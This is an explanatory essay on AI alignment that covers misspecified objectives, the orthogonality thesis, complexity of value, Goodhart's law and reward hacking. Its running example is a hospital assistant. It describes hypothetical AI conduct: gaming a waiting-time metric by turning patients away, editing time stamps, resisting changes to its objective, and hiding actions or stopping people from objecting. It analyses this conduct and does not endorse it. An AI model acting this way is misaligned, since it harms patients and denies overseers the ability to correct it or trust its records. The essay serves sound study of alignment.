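# Explicit Objectives, Implicit Human Values and the Instrumental Goals of AI Agents

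## The two problems and the terms they need

AI agents are computer systems that choose actions to reach a goal, which people have to supply. AI alignment is the effort to make these systems pursue what people want. Research on it deals with two problems that come from supplying a goal. First, people care about far more than they can write down, so the goal they supply usually leaves something out. Second, an agent that pursues a goal competently may have reason to stop anyone from changing it.

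Suppose a hospital tells an AI assistant, which controls admissions and staff rosters, to cut the average waiting time in the emergency department. On a typical day, nine patients wait 30 minutes each and one, with a complicated case, waits 330, so the average is 60 minutes. If the assistant puts another nurse on duty, the average will probably fall to 40. If it turns the complicated case away, the average falls to 30, because the records only include patients who join the queue. Nobody at the hospital wants patients turned away, but the instruction doesn't rule it out.

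### Agents, utilities and rewards

Computer scientists use the word "agent" loosely, and Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, applies it to anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats and nations. The hospital's assistant is an agent in a narrower sense, because it chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve a goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes how developers build such a system around a language model. A user types an objective in ordinary words, the model drafts a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and updates it as results come in.

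A utility function gives each outcome a number. The assistant's could be minus the average wait in minutes, so that a 40-minute average is worth −40 and a 30-minute average −30. Since the results of an action are seldom certain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o ranges over the outcomes it might have, and EU is the expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest EU. If the extra nurse has an 80% chance of bringing the average down to 40 and a 20% chance of leaving it at 60, that option scores 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × (−60) = −44. Turning the patient away scores −30 for certain, so the maximiser does that. The arithmetic is correct, but the utility function has no term for what happens to the patient.

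Russell traces the averaging of outcomes to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld and the idea of utility to Daniel Bernoulli. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be treated as maximising expected utility. One condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The conditions restrict only how preferences fit together, so, as Tarsney points out, maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

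In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, designers supply a reward function: a numerical signal that scores the system's behaviour as it goes along. The hospital might score its assistant every evening with minus that day's average wait. The system learns a policy, a rule that settles what to do in each situation, and training pushes the policy towards the highest expected value of

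r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. The assistant's final goal is a lower average, and getting a login to the admissions database is an instrumental goal. An agent can pursue an instrumental goal without any feeling behind it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of tax returns, which people have no "drive" to file but file anyway because not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of much else they want.

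### Wiener's warning and the standard model

In December 1959, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisms and machines), gave a lecture in Chicago on machines that learn. *Science* published it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener was impressed by checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he imagined similar machines making decisions with serious consequences. A machine running a bottle factory for maximum productivity could bankrupt the owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country.

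Wiener's warning applies when people use a machine that they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started. They had then better be sure, he wrote, that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". An owner who counts his bottles every week and can stop the line loses only a week's bottles. In this passage, Wiener was concerned with machines so fast that they finish before anyone has understood what they are doing. Elsewhere in the lecture he came closer to the second problem, observing that slave-owners wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

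Six decades later Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the practice that Wiener had worried about as the "standard model" of AI. In this model, people build a machine, give it a fixed objective, and count it as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve that objective. Route-finders with cost functions and reinforcement learners with reward functions both fit the model. Control theorists work in the same way when they minimise costs, as do statisticians when they minimise expected losses. Russell calls the model a mistake because he thinks people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly in the real world, though it suits simulated Go, where the rules define winning. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about the objective and learn about it from human behaviour.

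### Wanted, specified and acquired objectives

The phrase "the system's objective" can refer to what people want, what they specify, or what the system ends up pursuing after training. The hospital wants prompt treatment for everyone who needs it, the sickest first, and much else that no one would think to mention. It specifies the average recorded wait. A trained assistant may pursue neither. Suppose short waits in training always came on days when the waiting-room chairs were empty. An assistant that had learned to empty the chairs would then have earned the same rewards as one that had learned to shorten waits. The difference would show only on a day when empty chairs did not mean short waits. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

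*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) supplied terms for the two gaps. It calls the specified objective the *base objective*. If the trained system is itself an optimiser, one that searches for actions that do well by some internal goal, that goal is the *mesa-objective*. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. DeepMind has a similar scheme, which Analytics India Magazine summarises as wishes, blueprint and behaviour. Behaviour is easier to observe than an acquired goal, but it is weaker evidence of that goal than it seems, because systems with different goals can behave identically while their circumstances stay the same.

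The right repair depends on which gap is to blame. If the assistant refuses patients because refusals improve the score, the hospital can start by changing the score. But that may not fix an assistant that empties chairs, as long as empty chairs still go with good scores. No wording of the reward can rule out acquired goals that attach to the physical mechanism of feedback, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes. An assistant with write access to the time stamps could earn a high reward by editing them, whatever the reward function was. How far acquired goals stray in practice is disputed. The sceptical *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the known cases are mild and that many of them depend on very simple systems.

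With an assistant built on a language model, people specify an objective twice. The developers do it through the rewards they use in training, and the hospital does it again with the sentence it types. A bad result can come from either specification, or from a goal the model acquired in training that matches neither.

### The orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Being clever therefore doesn't guarantee that an assistant would see that turning patients away defeats the purpose, and stop. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could have a great deal of that skill and use it to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

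The "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and the thesis uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at planning.

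The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent system some chosen goal might be hard in practice. The thesis would still be true if every AI system ever built were kind. Readers often miss this, according to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which attributes this to the name, because statisticians use "orthogonal" to mean something close to "uncorrelated". The post reports a poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the post acknowledges that the wording and an early comment may have swayed the results. Bostrom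 also thinks that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, which implies that some pairings are likelier than others.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the possibility claim. In the strong form, almost any pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in any given environment, while in the weak form, almost any pairing can exist in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples, in which circumstances give an agent reason to rewrite its own goal, count only against the strong form.

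Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the orthogonality thesis cannot support the fear that AI will escape human control, because the two assume different kinds of intelligence. The fear assumes a greater form of human general intelligence, while the thesis assumes a narrower skill at reaching given goals. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts that such a system could revise its goals but denies that this ability gives it a motive to do so. A system whose only final goal is to make paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics, but changing that goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, which counts against the change by the system's own standard. This reply seems enough to defend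 orthogonality as a claim about what is possible, but it leaves open how often training would produce a system with so rigid a goal.

Another objection comes from metaethics. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If both views are right and the moral truths are knowable, a superintelligence would seem bound to be moral. Dung answers that internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. It implies that a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills has not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this does not make the machine less dangerous.

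The objection most relevant to real systems concerns how minds develop. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence has values built into it. That is evidence about evolved minds, but in reinforcement learning, Dung notes, designers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, such as a video-game score, as long as rewards are not too rare. He leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks from just any reward. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) raises the intermediate possibility that an AI able to revise its own goals would settle on one of a limited number of end points, in which case designers would need to start it close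 to a good one.

### How the problems combine

A clumsy assistant with the wrong objective barely changes the hospital's average wait, while a competent one discovers that refusals lower it, so the harm from a wrong objective can grow with skill. Suppose the managers notice and decide to change the objective. The change will lead to longer average waits, which is a bad outcome by the assistant's current objective. An agent that reasons about consequences would therefore have some reason to prevent the change, and the claim of instrumental convergence is that agents with a very wide range of final goals would have reasons of this kind. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts such an agent with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a capable agent with a conflicting objective would work against the clean-up.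 This is why there is interest in corrigibility, an agent's disposition to let its operators correct, modify or shut it down. Either problem would be easier to manage without the other. Managers can repair a wrong objective in an assistant that accepts correction, provided they notice in time, and an assistant that guards its objective is much less of a worry if the objective is right.

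## What separates an explicit objective from implicit values

An explicit objective is a goal that a person or program can evaluate as written, such as a reward function, a score or a literal instruction. Implicit values are what people care about and would use to judge an outcome, but have not stated and often cannot state in full. The hospital's managers never told their assistant to see every patient who turns up, but they would bring up that requirement first if they learned it had turned someone away.

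Whether an objective is explicit is separate from whether it is precise. "Keep waits reasonable" is explicit but doesn't define "reasonable", and even "average wait" leaves open whether the wait is measured from the door or from the desk. The managers may never have told the assistant that each blood sample must carry the name of the person it came from, but that requirement is exact. A precise objective can also be badly incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete, but the parties don't intend delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

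### Four ways for a value to be implicit

People leave some values unstated because they take them for granted. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later someone puts a vase in its path. If the reward counts only boxes, the robot has no reason to go around the vase. Its designer would have said "don't break the vase" if anyone had asked. The same thing can happen between people. *Value is Complex and Fragile* describes a man in Oxford who asked a virtual assistant in India to find him a bike he could buy that day. The assistant sent a list of bikes from all over the world. He asked for local ones and got expensive ones, asked for cheap ones and got children's bikes, then asked for adult bikes and got ones that needed repair. The paper notes that people usually understand each other better than this.

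Other values are known but hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. An experienced nurse may see that a quiet patient needs a doctor soon, but any rule she writes will miss cases that she would catch. An assistant would probably learn more from her past decisions than from her rule.

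Values also conflict, and people often don't trade them off at a fixed rate. A score such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ makes one unit of x₁ worth w₁/w₂ units of x₂ in every situation. But a hospital might put speed ahead of privacy after a train crash and let nurses call out patients' injuries across the waiting room, yet not allow this on a quiet Monday. A more complicated formula could handle that, because someone could list the circumstances that change the rate. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) describes a harder case, in which one person gives up fancy meals to make full use of an artistic talent and another accepts drudgery for a big house with a garden. According to the essay, people create such commitments in the course of choosing. If that is right, no exchange rate existed beforehand for a formula to record or an observer to find.

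Finally, a value can be unsettled because nobody has yet faced the case. For example, the hospital probably has no view on whether a patient should be able to send software to hold a place in the queue, and asking the managers would prompt them to form one. Asking works much better for what people take for granted, since they already know the answer.

### The Outcome Pump

A thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), shows how much a wish can leave out. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. It has no mind, only a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Users can also give each outcome o its own reset probability r(o). If P(o) is the outcome's ordinary probability, its new probability is proportional to

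P(o) × (1 − r(o))

With a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin lands tails 99 times in 100.

The user is in a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so he holds up her photograph for its scanners and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button that makes a reset almost certain if the user presses it, but a burning beam kills him before he can reach it.

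Yudkowsky goes on to consider repairs to the wish, and then other things the user would care about. Put together as a series of clauses, they look like this:

| Clause added | What the wish still permits |
|---|---|
| Get her far from the building's centre | An explosion throws her body clear |
| Don't scatter the building | She falls from an upper window and breaks her neck |
| Get her outside, with the walls still standing | A rescue worker carries out her body after the fire |
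| Keep her alive | She survives with horrible burns |
| Keep her unhurt | A giant purple monster rescues her and leaves her traumatised |
| Spare her the trauma | A wormhole drops her on a desert island |
| Keep her in touch with her family | Someone else dies in the course of the rescue |

The early repairs forbid particular ways she could die, and the Pump finds another. Even a clause that directly protects her life leaves out her health, her state of mind and everyone else. The last row also raises questions the user may be unable to answer. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but he may not know whether he would accept the death of a convicted murderer, or two, or the loss of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. If only her head can be saved, and a team is waiting outside to freeze it, he may not know whether a frozen head is a person. Yudkowsky concludes that "there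 is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

The danger also depends on how strongly the Pump changes the odds. Suppose firefighters have a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother 20 metres, and an explosion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of throwing her 100 metres. If 1 − r(o) is 10,000 times as large for the explosion as for the rescue, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. If it is only five times as large, the rescue remains 200 times as likely. Yudkowsky allows for this by putting genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" in a separate category.

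In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying people were misreading the essay as a prediction that machines would struggle to understand human values. He wrote that the essay was about how much information it takes to specify what an AI should want, and that an AI might understand human values without wanting to follow them.

### The complexity-of-value argument

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky sets out the general argument that an AI will not do acceptably well with a simple goal if it gets no further information from humans once it is built. "Simple" here means low in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The argument assumes the orthogonality thesis, because otherwise a clever enough AI might arrive at good goals by itself. It then adds three premises.

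The first premise is that human values are intrinsically complex, meaning that they contain many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He argues against the view that freedom matters only because it makes people happy. A powerful happiness-maximiser would look for more effective ways to produce happiness than freedom, and would end up with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. Anyone who finds that outcome bad seems to care about something besides happiness.

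Even "worthwhile happiness" takes a lot of specifying. In Yudkowsky's imagined exchange, the AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When its programmers object, it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and then a human in a simulated world. The programmers then have to explain that relationships should be real, which raises the question of what makes a relationship good.

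The second premise is that these values are incompressible, meaning that no elegant principle captures them. Yudkowsky thinks Jeremy Bentham failed when he tried to reduce all value to pleasure, as did the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber when he tried to reduce it to compressing sensory information. Yudkowsky also argues by counting that most strings of 1,000 bytes cannot be compressed, and that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be cut to 990 bytes. The actual fraction is far smaller, below one in 10²⁴, because saving 10 bytes means saving 80 bits.

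The third premise is that value is fragile, so a description that is nearly right can lose nearly everything. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, if the missing bytes required that someone be conscious. Yudkowsky's earlier *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind with almost every human value except boredom, which replays one excellent experience until the end of time. It also describes a mind that has the feelings of discovery and love but does not care whether it has discovered anything or found anyone to love. The essay adds that only some omissions would be this destructive.

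If all three premises hold, there may be no simple hand-written goal that secures 90% of the available value, or even 20%. But the conclusion is only that there is "no simple and non-meta solution", so an AI could still get its values from people indirectly. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a conference paper by Yudkowsky, recommends that approach. It describes the problem as solvable, though not simply, and proposes that an AI learn human values in detail as a basis for further reflection.

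### How well the premises hold up

A committed hedonist would reject the premise of intrinsic complexity and welcome the happy brains. Yudkowsky accepts that the premise can't be proved without settling some questions in metaethics. This may not matter much in practice, because most people would refuse to live in the hedonist's world, and an AI that built it would have failed them whether or not the hedonist is right. Another way to shorten the list is to treat some items as instrumental. A comment on the post *On the fragility of values* suggests that people value autonomy only for what it brings, so leaving it out as a final goal would lose nothing. But an AI that could deliver those benefits without autonomy would have no reason to preserve it, and many people would object to losing it.

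The counting argument for incompressibility is weak because it applies to strings picked at random, whereas human values came from evolution and culture. The digits of π look patternless too, but a short program can print them. Yudkowsky himself mentions that a fairly simple program might in principle find human values by re-running evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared. He sets this aside because it would take unrealistic computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

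A more practical possibility is that human values can be described briefly to a system that already has a good model of people. Let K(V) be the length of the shortest description of human values, and K(V | M) the length of the shortest description given a detailed model M of people. K(V | M) could be small even if K(V) is enormous, because the second description only has to point to the right part of the model. Language models may already contain much of such a model, but they would not necessarily act on it. A small K(V | M) is consistent with Yudkowsky's conclusion. The one wish he considers safe to make, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", is a short description of this kind.

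The difficulty in making human values explicit is identifying the right target. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* argues that human values have no satisfactory definition and that the standard concept of preference is inadequate. It proposes defining them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a simpler proposal, to train machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wire the result as the values of more capable machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. According to *Magical Categories*, Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build hard-wired recognition of human expressions. Even if he is right, recognising a smile perfectly doesn't show whether the person's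 life is going well.

Whether value is fragile depends partly on how values combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI maximises nine of them while the tenth falls to zero. The result is 9 out of 10 if the scores add, but zero if they multiply. Consciousness seems to multiply, since beauty and adventure are worth little with nobody there to enjoy them. A world without adventure, though, might still be fairly good. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that in very large futures, the values that keep growing with resources will outweigh the rest if values add, so a designer could leave the rest out, but not if values multiply.

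The tenth value also has to fall a long way, and leaving it out of the objective doesn't guarantee that it will. Another comment on *On the fragility of values* notes that the modern world emits a great deal of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximise it. The post itself argues that values are fragile when people first define them but fairly robust once spelled out. Suppose we add an irrelevant goal W, which is always between 0 and 1, to the correct utility function U. An agent that maximises U + W will never give up more than one unit of U, because W cannot make up a larger loss. So adding a small, bounded mistake to a complete description does little harm, whereas in the boredom example the description is missing something.

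How bad a partial loss is also depends on the scale. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* puts extinction at 0% and the best achievable future at 100%, and asks how easily a future could score above 50%. If that is hard, futures that most people would call wonderful may score below 50%, and a 60% chance of the best future with a 40% chance of extinction would be better than the certainty of such a wonderful future. Forethought finds this counterintuitive but still argues against the view that a great future is easy to reach. On this scale, a future can lose most of the possible value and still be a good place to live, so the claim that value is fragile is less alarming than it sounds.

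### Whether ethics can be codified

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether morality can be written down as principles. Bentham thought one principle was enough. In 1930, W. D. Ross argued that there were several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, but no general rule for ranking them when they conflict. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy go further and deny that a consideration must always count the same way. If you borrowed a book, that is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but perhaps not if the lender stole it from a library.

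The vase example has the same feature. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, so nobody cares about the vase. They also imagine that the vase is sacred and that the patients believe breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery. A rule with exceptions for both cases would still need more exceptions for other cases.

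Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered the particularists in 2000 by pointing to how people learn moral words. Children learn to use "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases more or less as others do, so there must be some pattern for them to pick up. This seems a good reason to think that a machine could learn the pattern too, but it doesn't follow that anyone could write it out. Yudkowsky similarly says that a finite message could describe all of a person's judgements but need not be short. If the particularists are right, designers would do better to reproduce the ability to judge than to keep lengthening a list of principles.

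### What fills the gaps in a contract

Employers face the same problem when they hire someone, and economists have studied it for decades. The ideal contract would be a complete contingent contract, which specifies the employee's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists at first assumed that employers could tune incentives to cover everything they cared about. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) compares this to designing an objective function that covers everything people care about.

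Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that, in practice, nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency. People fail to imagine some possibilities, drafting terms for others costs too much, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. They see close parallels in AI, where designers also fail to think of everything and have limited time, and where no known learning method can implement some rewards. Parties who expect to learn more may also deliberately leave a term open to renegotiate later, much as designers plan to revise a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

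They also draw a lesson about incentives from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Paying teachers according to test scores may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Likewise, as long as the hospital has no good way to score careful diagnosis, it might do better to weaken the reward for short waits, even though waits are easy to measure.

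Human contracts work fairly well despite their gaps. Suppose an employer pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and their contract doesn't mention vases. If a vase is in her way, she walks around it because she knows that breaking it might mean having to pay for it, losing her job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed. The law and shared norms supply an implied term, which both sides can rely on when they sign. Norms also limit what the employer can demand, so she doesn't have to finish the job if he locks her out. If they disagree about what the contract implies, they can go to court.

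An AI would need some substitute for all this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want an AI that can predict how a particular community would judge an action in its context, and that treats a prediction of "wrongful" as a loss. They think programming in the community's norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. Fines and dismissals are hard to apply to a machine, but this loss is closer to guilt and shame, which people feel even when they only imagine being judged. Predicting a community's judgements would also differ from learning an individual's preferences, since norms emerge from how a group behaves.

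If an AI lost points only when people actually disapproved, it could avoid the loss by hiding what it had done, or by stopping them from objecting, as the Outcome Pump did when the beam killed its user. Designers would have to make the loss depend on what people would think if they knew the facts. Even then, the AI would inherit the community's mistakes, because groups sometimes punish people for doing the right thing.

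Prediction also works better for some gaps than for others. Almost everyone agrees that ordinary vases shouldn't be broken, so an AI could probably learn to avoid them. There may be no judgement to predict on a question that nobody has settled. People take such questions to court, and others can then follow the decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need specialised legal institutions. In the meantime, the hospital's assistant would need someone to ask before turning a patient away, and a reason to wait for the answer.

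## What happens when an incomplete objective is optimised

Suppose the hospital's assistant has nobody to ask, and pursues its objective as well as it can. Staff time and money are limited, and an optimiser will sacrifice whatever its objective omits if doing so achieves more of what the objective includes. An objective that covers half of what the hospital cares about can therefore deliver less than half the value, because the things it omits can get worse.

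This makes an omission worse than a noisy measurement. If the hospital tries 20 rosters and its clocks are unreliable, the roster with the shortest recorded wait is probably good, though its true wait is probably a bit longer than recorded. The hospital still does better than by picking a roster at random. Random errors are as likely to favour one roster as another, but an omission always favours taking staff from work the objective leaves out, because they can then do work that it counts.

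For example, suppose the department has 100 staff hours a day. The assistant assigns x hours to moving the queue along and y hours to careful diagnosis, and the day is worth √x + √y to the hospital, so each extra hour on either task helps less than the one before. Instead of this value, the assistant maximises a proxy, which is x alone.

| Queue hours (x) | Diagnosis hours (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
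| 25 | 75 | 13.66 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.66 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

As queue hours rise from 25 to 50, the assistant does what the hospital wants, and managers who checked would conclude that the proxy works. At 75 hours the proxy has tripled, but the day is worth no more than it was at 25. The last hour added to the queue reduces the day's value most, because it adds 0.05 to the first term and takes 1 from the second.

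If the day's value is √x + √y, it is still worth 10 when nobody does any diagnosis. The formula ln x + ln y is better suited to something people cannot do without. Under it, the value rises from 7.54 to 7.82 at x = 50, drops to about zero at x = 99.99, and then falls without limit as y approaches zero.

The damage also depends on how far y can fall. If the law required 36 hours of diagnosis, the assistant would stop at x = 64, and the day would be worth 8 + 6 = 14, more than at the start. If the value were x + y, moving hours from one to the other would make no difference.

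### When an omission becomes costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective reduces human utility. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. A resource constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the world step by step to maximise the proxy.

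If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would improve the robot's proxy score, so it would not have settled.

As the 36-hour rule shows, ending up at the floor can be harmless. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level u if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must have a low enough floor. The result holds whichever attributes the designers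 chose and however the robot optimises them.

The paper illustrates this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

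The theorem assumes that the robot's objective is fixed and that the robot optimises it indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing either assumption can help. If the robot could hold every missing attribute constant, any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. This is hard to arrange because the designers would have to protect many attributes they haven't listed.

A more practical remedy is for the designers to review the proxy regularly and change it to whatever would currently add the most value per extra unit of resources. A proxy can be a good instruction for a week even if it would be ruinous for the assistant to pursue it forever. In the staffing example, one more hour spent on queues is initially worth about 1/(2√25) = 0.10, and one more hour spent on diagnosis about 1/(2√75) = 0.06, so the managers should ask for faster queues. They should stop asking once each task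 gets 50 hours, because an extra hour is then worth the same on either.

But this remedy works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and lets them replace its objective. If the robot might sharply reduce one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the only instruction that is safe in the worst case is to switch off immediately.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

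The general idea predates this research. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

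The unreliable clocks are an example of regressional Goodhart. If a measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, selecting for a high M also selects for noise. When G and the noise are independent, have a mean of zero and vary equally, the expected value of G is half of M. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest to beat. Both can be right, because a hospital that knows how unreliable its clocks are can discount the winning roster's score, and that roster is still the best choice on the evidence.

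Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to unusual situations in which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For instance, an instrument may underestimate wind speeds beyond its design limits. In the staffing example, too, anyone who had seen only days with 25 to 50 queue hours would have found that more queue hours meant better days. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

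In causal Goodhart, optimising a measure breaks its link to the goal. Wind speeds may show where to build windmills, but building enough of them slows the wind. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without teaching students anything. A hospital assistant that edited its time stamps would likewise improve the measure without improving what it was meant to track.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs only when there is another agent with its own goals. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Similarly, if a health service rewarded hospitals for short waits, some hospitals might send difficult cases elsewhere.

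These forms often occur together, but they need different fixes. Better clocks would help with noise, and data from more varied days would help with extreme cases. Neither would help much with an assistant that edits the records, because the edited records would still look excellent.

### Reward hacking and when a proxy is safe

In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described what became the best-known example of a bad reward function. A system trained to play a boat-racing game got high scores by circling to collect power-ups instead of following the course. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want.

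Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies rule it out altogether. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π can expect and J₂(π) the proxy reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and the true objective are a hackable pair if some switch from one policy to another improves the proxy result but makes the true result worse. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable.

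Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable and leaving out the kitchen does no harm, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

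Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy does do harm if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten has a proxy score of 0.9 but a true value of 1.9. The same proxy is now hackable, because it scores the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if switching policies can raise it while lowering the true reward. They prove that when an agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

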